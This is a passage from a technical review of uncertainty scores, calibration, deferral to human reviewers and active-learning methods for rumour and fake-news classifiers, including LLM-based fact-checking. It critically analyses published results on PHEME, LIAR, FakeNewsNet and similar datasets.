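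The learned noise score changes even more. It was by far the best score on PHEME when events were pooled, and Kochkina and Liakata recommend it for uneven datasets of that kind, but the whole gain disappears within events. The pooled score had probably been removing entire events on which the network did badly, since accuracy ranged from 6% on the Ferguson unrest to 59% on the Ottawa shooting. A score that identified such events would be very useful, but these noise values came from nine different networks, and a newsroom would have only one. The flaw in Kochkina and Liakata's printed training loss is another reason to doubt the score.

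Dropout disagreement did not help on every event either. When half of each event's conversations were removed, accuracy rose from 0.588 to 0.674 on the Sydney siege and from 0.353 to 0.422 on Charlie Hebdo. It fell on four of the nine events:

| Event | All conversations | Least uncertain half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gurlitt art collection | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| Prince in Toronto | 0.240 | 0.174 |
| Germanwings crash | 0.139 | 0.118 |
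| Ferguson unrest | 0.062 | 0.014 |

On Ferguson, where nearly all the rumours stayed unverified, the classifier was wrong on 98.6% of the half on which its runs agreed most. The three events on which it was least accurate before deferral are among these four, so deferral failed where a newsroom would have needed it most.

Waiting for more replies did not help much. Kochkina and Liakata recalculated the uncertainty after each reply and used the prediction from the point of lowest uncertainty. Accuracy on PHEME rose from 0.385 to 0.395 with the variation ratio and to 0.398 with the noise score. Even this small gain depends on hindsight, because the point of lowest uncertainty is known only after the conversation ends. In one example, the network correctly called a rumour true after the second tweet, with low uncertainty, then changed its answer to false as the discussion went on. Long conversations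 lowered softmax confidence but did not strongly affect disagreement between dropout runs, which is one advantage of using repeated runs.

The dropout rate also had to be tuned. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 at prediction time improved rejection on all three datasets, and 0.5 improved it further on two of them, but 0.7 made it worse on PHEME and Twitter 15.

### Calibration of the rumour scores

Kochkina and Liakata subtracted each uncertainty score from 1 to get a confidence score, and measured expected calibration error. They then applied histogram binning, which groups predictions by score and replaces each score with the share of correct predictions in that group on held-out data. Each cell in the table shows the error before and after binning.

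| Score | PHEME | Twitter 15 | Twitter 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.646, then 0.173 | 0.265, then 0.056 | 0.191, then 0.164 |
| Learned noise | 0.683, then 0.088 | 0.333, then 0.039 | 0.196, then 0.079 |
| Variation ratio | 0.492, then 0.111 | 0.216, then 0.062 | 0.121, then 0.044 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.292, then 0.119 | 0.119, then 0.065 | 0.080, then 0.058 |
| Variance | 0.295, then 0.108 | 0.144, then 0.066 | 0.109, then 0.056 |

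The dropout scores start out better calibrated than softmax confidence, but some of that advantage comes from how variance is converted to confidence. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so 1 minus the variance is always at least 0.75. With an accuracy of 0.278 on PHEME, the calibration error should be at least 0.47. The published figure is 0.295, probably because of a further rescaling that the paper does not describe.

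Binning reduced most of the calibration errors to a similar level, so using a held-out set improved calibration more than the choice of score did. Binning does not fix the PHEME classifier, which is right only 28% of the time. Its calibrated confidence would be near 0.28 for most rumours, and at almost any cost of review they would all go to human reviewers.

### Dropout in fake news classifiers

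Fake news classifiers built on large pre-trained networks often apply MC dropout to only part of the system. Das, Basak and Dutta (2021), in *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned several language models, including RoBERTa and XLNet, and averaged their predictions. A small network then combined this average with facts about the source, such as the share of training items from the same web domain or author that were labelled real. They used MC dropout only in this small network because they considered it "not feasible" inside the language models.

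The spread between runs therefore reflects uncertainty about how to combine the inputs, but not about what the language models have learned. If every language model has picked up the same shortcut, they will all give the small network the same confident, wrong prediction, and its runs will probably agree. The source features make this more likely. In the COVID-19 posts that Das and colleagues used, all 274 training items that linked to Sky News were real.

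Dropout improved the probabilities in most of their comparisons. On the COVID-19 posts, with averaged predictions as input, log loss fell from 0.095 to 0.068 and F1 rose from 0.9832 to 0.9836. On FakeNewsNet, log loss fell from 0.300 to 0.246 and F1 rose from 0.9094 to 0.9115. But when the small network received the language models' predictions separately, log loss on the COVID-19 posts worsened from 0.154 to 0.225. These measures assess the averaged probabilities. Das and colleagues also calculated the variance across runs, but did not test whether it was higher for wrong predictions.

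Their system also has a fixed rule that can override the network's prediction. If more than 88% of the training items from a username or web domain had the same label, the rule gives that label to a new COVID-19 post from that source. The variance still describes the network's original prediction, so it could mislead a reviewer who used it to pick doubtful cases.

Uncertainty can also be used to decide how much weight to give a model's prediction against a crowd's judgement. Chai, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Fake News on Social Media*, ran BERT with MC dropout on 1,900 news items from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and used the mean and variance of the runs to define a normal distribution. They built a second distribution from users' comments, weighted by how often each user had been right and how hard those items were. A small network combined the two distributions, and the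 mean of the combined distribution determined the label.

Adding dropout to BERT raised accuracy from 84.38% to 87.50%, and fusing it with the comments raised it to 89.84%. All these figures are multiples of 1/128, so the test set seems to have contained only 128 items. The classifier would then have labelled 108 items correctly without dropout, 112 with it and 115 with the comments as well. A difference of four items is too small to show that dropout helped.

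The fusion step has a more basic problem. It draws samples from both distributions and fits a single normal distribution to all of them. With equal numbers of samples, the mean of the fitted distribution is halfway between the two means, however wide or narrow each distribution is. Suppose BERT gives a 0.90 probability that an item is fake, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the commenters give 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Weighting each by its precision would give 0.90, but the fitted distribution has a mean of 0.60. The reliability estimates would then have no effect on the label. The results fit this reading, because a simple average of the probabilities scored 89.06% (114 of 128 items).

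The results from the first hour after publication support the same conclusion. Few people had commented by then, and the fused system did worse than BERT alone. If it had given those few comments little weight, it should have done about as well as BERT.

Puczyńska, Djenouri and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Driven Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Reliable Fake News Detection* (2025), compared uncertainty methods on FakeNewsNet and ISOT, using a small classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. One method was a variant of dropout that removes words from the article itself and is more likely to remove frequent words. They compared it with MC dropout, an ensemble, and bootstrapping, which trains each network on a random resample of the data. The table shows the methods' calibration errors.

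| Method | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word dropout | 0.333 | 0.118 |
| MC dropout | 0.135 | 0.356 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.087 | 0.291 |
| Ensemble | 0.113 | 0.299 |

Of the four methods, word dropout was the worst on FakeNewsNet and the best on ISOT, while MC dropout ranked third on FakeNewsNet and last on ISOT. A team that used one dataset to choose a method would have made a poor choice for the other.

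The figures may not be reliable. Puczyńska and colleagues also combined word dropout with MC dropout, and they report an error on FakeNewsNet of 0.213 in their main comparison but 0.039 in their test of different settings, for what appear to be the same settings. On ISOT, the ensemble's error for articles with a predicted probability above 0.9 was 0.475. That would mean about half of its most confident predictions were wrong, on a dataset that other simple classifiers separate almost perfectly. A mistake in the calculation seems at least as likely.

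Puczyńska and colleagues, like Chai and colleagues, split their data at random, so the publisher's house style that reveals the label in ISOT is just as common in the test articles as in the training articles. None of the three studies tested whether removing the most uncertain items improved accuracy on the rest, and Puczyńska and colleagues did not include plain softmax confidence in their comparison.

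### When a large language model gives the verdict

Newer systems often ask a large language model to judge a claim. A team that uses a commercial model through an online interface cannot switch on dropout or train an ensemble. It can let the model decline to answer, ask how confident it is, ask the same question several times, or read the probabilities of the words in its answer if the provider supplies them. Asking several times resembles MC dropout, but the weights stay the same, and the answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Their spread is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty in the weights.

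In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), excluding the statements that GPT-4 could not classify well improved results by 14 points on LIAR and 8 points on LIAR-New, a later set of PolitiFact statements. Such exclusions can leave most statements unclassified. *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) used the 1,030 statements in LIAR-New that people had marked as hard or impossible to check without more context. One example is "We need filibuster reform, and I've always been very clear about that", which nobody can check without knowing the speaker.

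When GPT-4 had to answer, it gave a verdict on 93% of these statements and was right on 79% of them, less than the 85% it would have scored by always answering "false". When it could decline, its accuracy rose to 91%, but it answered only 17% of the statements, which would have left more than 850 of the 1,030 for a reviewer.

Orlovskiy and colleagues then had GPT-4 ask for the missing information, while a second copy of the model played the user and answered from PolitiFact's article. The share of statements answered rose only to 23%, and accuracy stayed at 91%. Given the whole article without its verdict, GPT-4 answered 69% of the statements and was right on 99% of those. For these statements, then, GPT-4 deferred mostly because it lacked evidence, and finding that evidence helped far more than a better uncertainty score could have.

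Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, compared stated confidence with repeated sampling on LIAR. GPT-4 rated each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A second request showed it its own answer and asked how certain it was. Calibration error was 0.260 for this stated certainty. For repeated sampling, the best score was the average distance of ten ratings $a_i$ from the midpoint:

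$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_i - 50|$$

Its calibration error was 0.139, and a weighted mix of the two, with nine-tenths of the weight on sampling, reached 0.076.

The best-performing score is the ratings' average distance from 50, which does not measure how much they disagree. Ratings of 90, 10, 90 and 10 score 40, the same as four ratings of 90. Scores that did measure spread, such as the standard deviation, had errors above 0.35. Repeating the rating also added little, since the best-performing score's error was still 0.168 with the randomness setting at zero, when the ratings should be nearly identical. As with dropout on rumours, most of the information was available from a single run.

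Stated certainty was also a weak basis for deferral. GPT-4 was right on 68.6% of the statements where it gave a certainty above 50 and 52.1% of those where it gave one below 50. Its overall accuracy was 66.0%, so about one statement in six must have been in the lower group. If those went to a person, GPT-4's accuracy on the rest would be less than three points above its overall accuracy.

A low calibration error can hide this. Giving every verdict a confidence of 0.67, GPT-4's accuracy with the rating prompt, would produce a calibration error near zero and a Brier score (the mean squared error of the confidence) of 0.22. The mix with a calibration error of 0.076 had a Brier score of 0.334, worse than both that constant confidence and sampling alone (0.291).

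Later models still overstate their confidence. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, two Gemini 2.5 models and others on three fact-checking benchmarks. They replaced stated confidence with a mix of two signals. The first is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to words meaning "true" and "false". For the second, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and another model scores how much the explanations contradict each other. Calibration error fell from 0.235 to 0.129 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, and from 0.394 to 0.208 for GPT-4o-mini on claims that need several pieces of evidence.

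The first signal can overstate certainty, because Wang and colleagues set it to its maximum whenever the two most probable words mean the same verdict. If "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21, the total probabilities of the two verdicts differ by only 0.10, but the signal is still set to its maximum.

One system sends doubtful claims to a web search instead of a person. On a benchmark where claims need several pieces of evidence, its F1 score for false claims with GPT-4o was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for an earlier system that also searches selectively. A web search may be a better first step than human review for claims that the public record can settle.

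A second model can be trained to predict when the language model is likely to be wrong, like the rejection classifier for rumours. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) did this for moderation of hate, violence and other harmful content, not specifically misinformation. The language model answers with one of four codes: yes, no, not enough evidence, or unclear policy. A simple linear model then predicts whether the answer is right from the probabilities of the codes, the stated confidence and the two inconclusive answers. Cases that lack evidence go to senior reviewers, and unclear policies prompt a change in the guidelines. Step-by-step reasoning made the language model more confident and worsened its calibration, so the reported results exclude it.

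Bachar and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy and cost on Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models than any single uncertainty score achieved. But their cost formula adds a cost for every missed error and subtracts one for every caught error, so it counts the same loss twice. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. By Chow's rule, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 64%, but their formula halves that threshold to 32%. The formula therefore sends too many cases to human review and overstates the savings.

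*Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's confidence in its verdicts on medical claims was lower for wrong and "unknown" answers than for right ones, although it did not always match the model's accuracy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which is not about misinformation, reports that entropy works better when combined with a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations. Both findings are consistent with the rumour results, in which even a badly calibrated score ranked cases usefully on familiar data and a trained second classifier did slightly better.

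On some benchmarks, the strongest recent models make so few errors that deferral can prevent almost none. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 web search, scholarly search and the ability to run code, and let it answer "uncertain". On 95 claims, it deferred six and was right on 87 of the other 89. The same model with only web search and no option to defer was right on 93 of the 95. Both versions made two errors, so the six deferrals would have taken reviewers' time without reducing the number of mistakes.

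Five of the six deferred claims rested on web pages, news or forums, and three of the six were true. Yang reads this as appropriate caution about weak evidence. The system that could defer had a higher calibration error than the one that could not (0.051 against 0.010), partly because the calculation counts every "uncertain" answer as wrong. Each system made only two errors, so 95 claims are too few to tell whether the caution justified the extra reviews. A useful test would need claims that the model often gets wrong, such as breaking rumours that nobody has reported on yet.

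## Choosing which posts to label next

When a reviewer checks a doubtful post, the classifier can train on the resulting label. Active learning picks posts whose labels would most improve later predictions, and these are often not the posts deferred to reviewers because the current prediction may be wrong.

### The labelling loop

Most research uses pool-based active learning, in which the program can score a large collection of unlabelled posts before people label any of them. Let $L$ be the labelled posts, $U$ the unlabelled pool and $b$ the number of posts people label per round.

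1. People label a small random sample of posts, which becomes $L$.
2. The program trains the classifier on $L$.
3. It computes an acquisition function $a(x)$ for every post $x$ in $U$.
4. People label the $b$ posts with the highest scores, and the program moves these from $U$ to $L$.
5. The program returns to step 2, unless the labelling budget has run out.

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that labelling one example per round does not work for neural networks, because one extra label has no measurable effect on the network and every round requires training it again. Batches solve both problems, but the posts in a batch are chosen without knowing each other's labels and can be nearly identical.

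### Scores for single posts

The simplest acquisition functions reuse the scores computed from the averaged class probabilities $\bar{p}$. Least confidence is $a(x) = 1 - \max_k \bar{p}_k$, and entropy sampling uses $a(x) = H(\bar{p})$. Both can use a single softmax output in place of $\bar{p}$, so neither needs repeated runs. Query by committee trains several models and picks the posts on which their votes differ most, often measured by the entropy of the vote shares.

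Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) uses the mutual information between a post's label and the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, started from the aim of narrowing the posterior over the weights as fast as possible. The best post is then the one whose label is expected to reduce the posterior's entropy most:

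$$a(x) = H[\theta \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, \mathcal{D}]\big]$$

Computing this directly would mean updating the posterior once for each possible label of each post, which is 20,000 updates for 10,000 posts and two classes. Houlsby and colleagues pointed out that the expression equals the mutual information, which can be computed from only the current posterior and the entropies of the predictions.

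In the earlier example, the five runs can be treated as five equally plausible settings of the weights, which have an entropy of 2.32 bits. For article B, the runs gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 that the article is fake. If a fact-checker labels it fake, Bayes' rule changes the plausibility of the five settings to 0.38, 0.02, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.20, and the entropy falls to 1.82 bits. The label "real" would reduce it by the same amount, so the expected reduction is 0.50 bits, which equals the mutual information in the earlier table. For article A, every run gave 0.5, so either label would leave the five settings equally plausible.

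| Article | Average probability of fake | Entropy | Place by entropy | BALD score | Place by BALD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | tied for first | 0 | tied for last |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | tied for first | 0.50 | first |
| C | 0.98 | 0.14 | last | 0 | tied for last |

### The case for BALD

The argument for BALD is that labels should go to the examples that can most reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. Houlsby and colleagues note that choosing by entropy alone can repeatedly select examples near the decision boundary or in noisy regions, where more labels add little information. A misinformation pool probably contains many articles like A, and labeling them under entropy sampling could take up much of a fact-checker's week.

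There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage carries over to practice. BALD aims to reduce uncertainty about all the weights, including those that matter only for posts the platform does not care about. Houlsby and colleagues accept that good predictions are the ultimate goal, but argue that expected error takes a lot of computation and that the eventual task may be unknown. They also describe a version that ignores uncertainty about parameters of no interest. With MC dropout, BALD may also keep selecting the same kind of post, because the dropout runs need not agree more as labels accumulate.

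Entropy and BALD both rank article C last because the classifier is confident about it. If that prediction is wrong, a correct label would be very useful. Random selection would sometimes pick the article.

### Scores for whole batches

The usual way to apply BALD to a batch is to take the $b$ highest scores, which counts the same information several times if the posts are alike. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, instead score the batch jointly:

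$$a(x_1, \dots, x_b) = H(y_1, \dots, y_b) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{b} H(y_i \mid \theta)\Big]$$

Suppose the pool also contains an identical repost of article B, and an article D for which the five runs give 0.85, 0.85, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5. BALD scores the repost 0.50 and D 0.31, so it would fill a batch of two with B and its copy. Once B is in the batch, the repost adds only 0.24 bits. D still adds its full 0.31, because the runs disagree about it in a different pattern, so BatchBALD picks B and D. This calculation requires the same five thinned networks to score every article, so a program that uses dropout has to switch off the same units for every article in each run.

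BatchBALD builds the batch one post at a time, each time adding the post that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the resulting batch's score is at least 63% of the best possible. On handwritten digits with batches of ten, BatchBALD typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. When they tripled the dataset with slightly altered copies, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD kept working. Reposts and lightly edited copies of a hoax would probably fill a social media pool with similar duplicates.

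The joint entropy covers every combination of labels in the batch. With two classes, there are 1,024 combinations for ten posts and about $10^{15}$ for fifty, so Kirsch and colleagues use a random sample of combinations after the first few posts. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, developed an approximation that needs less computation for large batches and tested it on images and text.

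Core-set selection ignores uncertainty and tries to cover the pool. Sener and Savarese choose new posts $s^1$ to add to the labelled posts $s^0$ so that no post is far from a labelled one:

$$\min_{s^1 : |s^1| \le b}\; \max_i \; \min_{j \in s^0 \cup s^1} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\Delta$ is a distance, usually between the internal features that the network computes for two posts. A greedy version repeatedly picks the post farthest from everything labelled so far. Under some assumptions, Sener and Savarese prove a limit on how much worse the network can do on the rest of the pool than on the labelled part. A new label tightens that limit only if it reduces the largest remaining distance. Reposts therefore get low priority, but a spam message or a post in another language would probably get a high one.

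BADGE (batch active learning by diverse gradient embeddings) combines uncertainty and variety. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, ask how much a label would change the network's last layer. Since the label is unknown, they use the predicted class $\hat{y}$. The part of the gradient that belongs to class $k$ is

$$g_k = \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = k]\big)\, z(x)$$

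where $z(x)$ holds the post's internal features. The program then draws posts at random, with a probability proportional to the squared distance between a post's gradient and the nearest one already in the batch. A long gradient means an uncertain post, and a large distance means a post unlike the others.

For two classes, the gradient's length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_{\hat{y}})$ times the length of $z(x)$. This factor is 0.71 for article A and 0.028 for article C. But if C is genuine, the factor for its true label is 1.39, nearly fifty times the estimate. Ash and colleagues prove that their estimate never exceeds the true length, but it is furthest off for confident mistakes.

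| Function | What it measures | Needs several runs or models | Accounts for the rest of the batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least confidence | 1 minus the largest class probability | no | no |
| Entropy | how evenly the probabilities spread | no | no |
| Query by committee | how far the models' votes differ | yes | no |
| BALD | information that one label gives about the weights | yes | no |
| BatchBALD | information that all the batch's labels give together | yes | yes |
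| Core-set | distance from the labelled posts | no | yes |
| BADGE | size and direction of the expected change to the last layer | no | yes |

Ash and colleagues ran 231 experiments on images and other non-text data. Choosing varied examples often helped more in the early rounds, while choosing uncertain ones often helped more in the later rounds. BADGE generally did as well as the better of the two. Core-set often did worse than random selection on complex data unless the network had a design suited to images.

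### Early results on text

Siddhant and Lipton (2018) made BALD popular for text with *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*. They started with a random 2% of each dataset, added 2% per round until they reached half of it, and retrained from scratch each time. The tasks were classifying sentences, finding names, and identifying who did what to whom.

Every form of active learning beat random selection, and BALD usually beat ordinary uncertainty sampling, though sometimes only slightly. BALD performed similarly with MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop. For finding names, active learning reached 98 to 99% of full-dataset performance with 20% of the labels, while random selection needed 50%. Active learning reduced the labeling needed by less on sentence classification, the task closest to misinformation detection.

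Siddhant and Lipton use the name BALD for the variation ratio, which counts the runs' votes and ignores their probabilities. Their results therefore support choosing posts on which the runs disagree, but they are weaker evidence for the information-theoretic argument. Their networks were also small and predate BERT-based classifiers.

### Rumours

In *Active Learning for Rumor Identification on Social Media*, Farinneya, Abdollah Pour and colleagues (2021) studied rumour detection, not verification, on the three PHEME events with more than 1,000 tweets each: the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the Ferguson unrest and the Sydney siege. For each event, they began with 20 random tweets and added 50 per round. The best classifier was a logistic regression on features from TweetBERT, a language model trained on tweets. The table gives its F1 score, averaged over the three events.

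| Share of the pool labelled | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least confidence | 60.8 | 76.6 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Random selection | 60.8 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Least confidence, starting from other events | 50.1 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 71.0 |

Least-confidence selection needed a quarter of the pool to match what random selection achieved with half. The pools averaged 740 tweets, so this saved about 185 labels per event. The saving is useful, but with the same number of labels, least-confidence selection improved F1 by only about two points. The choice of classifier mattered more, since logistic regression trained on randomly selected posts (74.5) did about as well as random forests trained on posts selected by least confidence (74.3).

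Newsrooms usually have labelled tweets from earlier events but none from the new one. When Farinneya and colleagues trained the starting classifier on all the other PHEME events, it scored 50.1 on the new event, ten points below a classifier trained on 20 of the event's own tweets. Adding a labelled quarter of the pool raised the score to 57.5. Adding the whole pool raised it to 71.0, still below the score of a classifier trained on 20 random tweets from the event and a random quarter of the pool. The old tweets outnumbered the new ones by at least four to one throughout, and every tweet counted equally in training. Farinneya and colleagues suggest weighting the examples, and other researchers have designed labelling methods for new domains.

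Farinneya and colleagues also tried committees of logistic regressions. With 25% of the pool labelled, a plain committee scored 66.8, far below least confidence, which they attribute to a lack of diversity among its members. Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given training set, so members trained on the same tweets would be almost identical, unlike neural networks with different random starting weights. Committees whose members were trained on different random resamples scored about 75. But with the whole pool labelled, when every method had the same tweets to learn from, the plain committee still reached only 68.3. Its choice of tweets cannot explain that ten-point deficit, so some of the problem probably lay in how the committee was trained or combined.

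Small differences between the strategies' scores may not reflect how well the strategies choose tweets. The single-model strategies all started with the same kind of classifier and 20 random tweets, but their average F1 scores ranged from 52.7 to 64.9 before they had chosen any tweets.

*A Comparative Analysis of Active Learning for Rumor Detection* (2023) is more favourable to committees. It compares query strategies on PHEME and on rumours from Weibo, with ten starting labels, a budget of 200 and hand-designed features such as facts about the user. A committee trained on random resamples did best across most classifiers. Uncertainty sampling did worse on PHEME than on Weibo, which the paper attributes to outliers and noisy posts, and decision trees sometimes got worse as uncertain posts accumulated. The paper concludes that 200 labels can come close to the accuracy of the full training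 set. But it doesn't compare the strategies with random selection, so labelling 200 randomly chosen posts might have worked as well.

### Fake news articles

In *Benchmarking Active Learning Techniques* (March 2026), Flesca, Gagliardi and colleagues compared six acquisition functions for a BERT classifier on articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop. The six were least confidence, entropy, BALD, BADGE, core-set and a k-means method, which groups the uncertain articles into clusters and selects the most central article in each for labelling. They started with 100 labelled articles, added 20 per round up to 400, and ran each method seven times. Entropy sampling was the most accurate overall on both datasets, and BALD was the least effective.

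| Dataset | Labels used | How chosen | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact | 480 | whole training set | 89.0% | 0.89 |
| PolitiFact | 280 | entropy | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| GossipCop | 3,492 | whole training set | 75.0% | 0.78 |
| GossipCop | 280 | entropy | 74.0% | 0.77 |
| GossipCop | 280 | k-means | 71.0% | 0.75 |

On PolitiFact, the classifier trained on fewer labels scored 2.5 points higher, but the full-data model was tested on only 60 articles, so the gap amounts to one or two articles. The reduction in labelling was also modest, because 280 labels are 58% of the training set. On GossipCop, a classifier trained on 280 labels scored within a point of one trained on 3,492. This could be because selecting by entropy picked out the most useful articles, or because a few hundred articles of any kind would have worked about as well. Flesca and colleagues did not include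 a random-choice baseline, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

Flesca and colleagues don't report standard deviations either, although they note that early results varied a lot with the first 100 articles. With two classes, least confidence and entropy rank articles identically, so from the same starting point they should choose the same articles. Flesca and colleagues still name entropy as the best method. Any gap between the two must come from random variation or a difference in the code, and entropy's lead over the other methods may be no more reliable.

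BALD clearly took more computing time than the other methods. On PolitiFact it took 6,076 seconds, while the others took between 3,993 and 4,135. On GossipCop it took 15,578 seconds, compared with 5,343 to 7,594 for the others, and Flesca and colleagues stopped it after 10 of the 15 rounds. For a team with a BERT classifier, BALD would have to choose noticeably better articles to justify the extra time, and these results give no evidence that it does.

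*Few Labels with Active Learning* (Alalawi, Alsuhaibani and colleagues, 2025) also uses a simple score to choose posts, the margin between the two most probable classes. It reports competitive results from few labels on four misinformation datasets in several languages.

### Checking claims against evidence

Choosing what to label by how much models disagree has worked better when the models differ in design. In *Active PETs*, Zeng and Zubiaga (2023) used base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. In each round, all six models voted, the larger ones with more votes, and people labelled the ten claim-evidence pairs with the highest vote entropy. The program then trained each model separately on all the labels so far, up to 300.

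On scientific claims, DeBERTa-large peaked at an F1 of 0.541 and the other five models between 0.345 and 0.409. Several models did not improve with random selection. On climate claims, four of the models peaked at around 0.4 with random selection and between 0.447 and 0.612 with the committee's choices. These scores are the highest points on each curve, and a team without a large labelled test set would not know when to stop labelling.

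Much of the gain seems to come from a better balance of classes among the labeled pairs. In the pool of scientific claims, 88.6% of the pairs were neutral and only 2.1% were contradictions. A random sample of 300 would include about six contradictions, compared with roughly thirty (about 10%) among the pairs the committee chose. When Zeng and Zubiaga used a more balanced pool, in which people had already found the right evidence, the gains shrank and the other active learning methods did about as well as random selection. False claims are also rare among ordinary posts, so active learning could be more useful there than on benchmarks with equal numbers of fake and real articles.

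Zeng and Zubiaga repeated examples from the rarer classes until all classes were the same size. This raised the F1 on scientific claims further, to between 0.497 and 0.587, without extra labelling. They tested this step only with their own method, so they do not show how much it would have helped random selection.

### Posts that labels cannot help with

Labeling does not resolve a model's uncertainty about some posts. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on questions about images, using five models and four datasets, and found that it did not beat random selection. They traced the failure to groups of questions that the models could not learn, such as those requiring outside knowledge, but that the eight selection methods they examined kept choosing. Active learning became more efficient when the pool contained fewer of these questions.

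Claims that need outside evidence cause the same problem for a classifier that reads only the text of a post. In principle, BALD should rank these posts low, as it does article A, but only if every run predicts even odds. If the runs instead give confident but conflicting predictions, BALD puts the post at the top of the list, as it does article B. In that case, a team could let annotators mark posts as impossible to judge from the text, then remove those posts from the pool but still send them to reviewers.

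### Annotators who make mistakes

Most active learning experiments look up stored labels and treat them as correct. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired crowd workers to label 3,000 texts from each of three datasets (news topics, consumer complaints and film genres). The workers were right on 74%, 79% and 56% of the texts on average and declined to label between 3% and 8%. The researchers then used eight methods to choose texts for a BERT classifier that had started with 500 correct labels.

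Entropy sampling did poorly on news topics, possibly because of the quality of its labels. The table shows how many of the labels were correct when the program picked a worker at random for each text.

| Dataset | Texts chosen at random | Texts chosen by entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film genres | 57% | 50% |

Texts that the classifier predicts with low confidence also seem harder for people to label, so uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels than random selection does. The effect would probably be worse for misinformation. The untrained labeller for *All-in-one* often disagreed with journalists, and rumours with uncertain predictions may well be harder to label than average.

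Asking several workers about the same text helped. On film genres, the best method chose only about four texts per round, had several people label each one, and got three correct labels. The worst method chose about 28 texts, used only the supposedly best worker for each, and got about 13 correct labels, so more than half of its new training examples were wrong. When annotators are unreliable, a few well-checked labels can be more useful than many labels from single workers.

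Repeated labelling has limits, however. None of the ten workers chose the official label for 89 of the 3,000 news texts, so no vote among them could have recovered it. One of these texts was a headline about currency traders' view of the dollar, which nine workers labelled business and one labelled sport. Its official label is world news, so the nine may have had the better answer. Fact-checkers can disagree with a dataset's verdict for similar reasons, such as when a claim is technically accurate but misleading.

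*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) studies methods that try to cover the pool, such as core-set, in settings where labels are few and unreliable. Mislabelling a representative example can leave its neighbourhood without a correct label. The paper's method finds such neighbourhoods and selects new examples from them, which improved results on several image datasets.

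### Labels that outlive the classifier

A team may replace its classifier within a year or two but keep its fact-checked labels much longer. Active learning makes those labels harder to reuse with a new classifier, because they are a biased sample selected using one particular model. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles, who wrote a standard survey of the field, as saying that the training set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it".

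In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), an LSTM trained on texts chosen by other types of model did worse than one trained on random texts. The problem seems smaller among newer models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) finds that transferring the chosen data between pre-trained transformers, such as BERT, is generally reasonable, although the gains can still disappear or become losses. Zeng and Zubiaga's committee may reduce the risk, since its six different models jointly chose which examples to label, and generally all did better with them than with random ones.

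Teams also get only one chance to choose an acquisition function. Siddhant and Lipton point out that a developer can usually compare many methods on the same labelled data, whereas active learning spends the labelling budget on its first run.

Choosing some posts at random is a useful precaution, and it had little effect on F1 in Farinneya and colleagues' experiments. Choosing 20% of each batch at random and the rest by least confidence gave an F1 of 77.5 with a quarter of the pool labelled, compared with 76.6 for least confidence alone. With half the pool labelled, the scores were 78.2 and 78.6. Random selection gives every post some chance of being labelled, including those that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. If the team keeps some of the random posts out of training, it can also use them to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the pool, because they are not biased towards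 difficult posts.

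## How misinformation data change across topics, platforms and time

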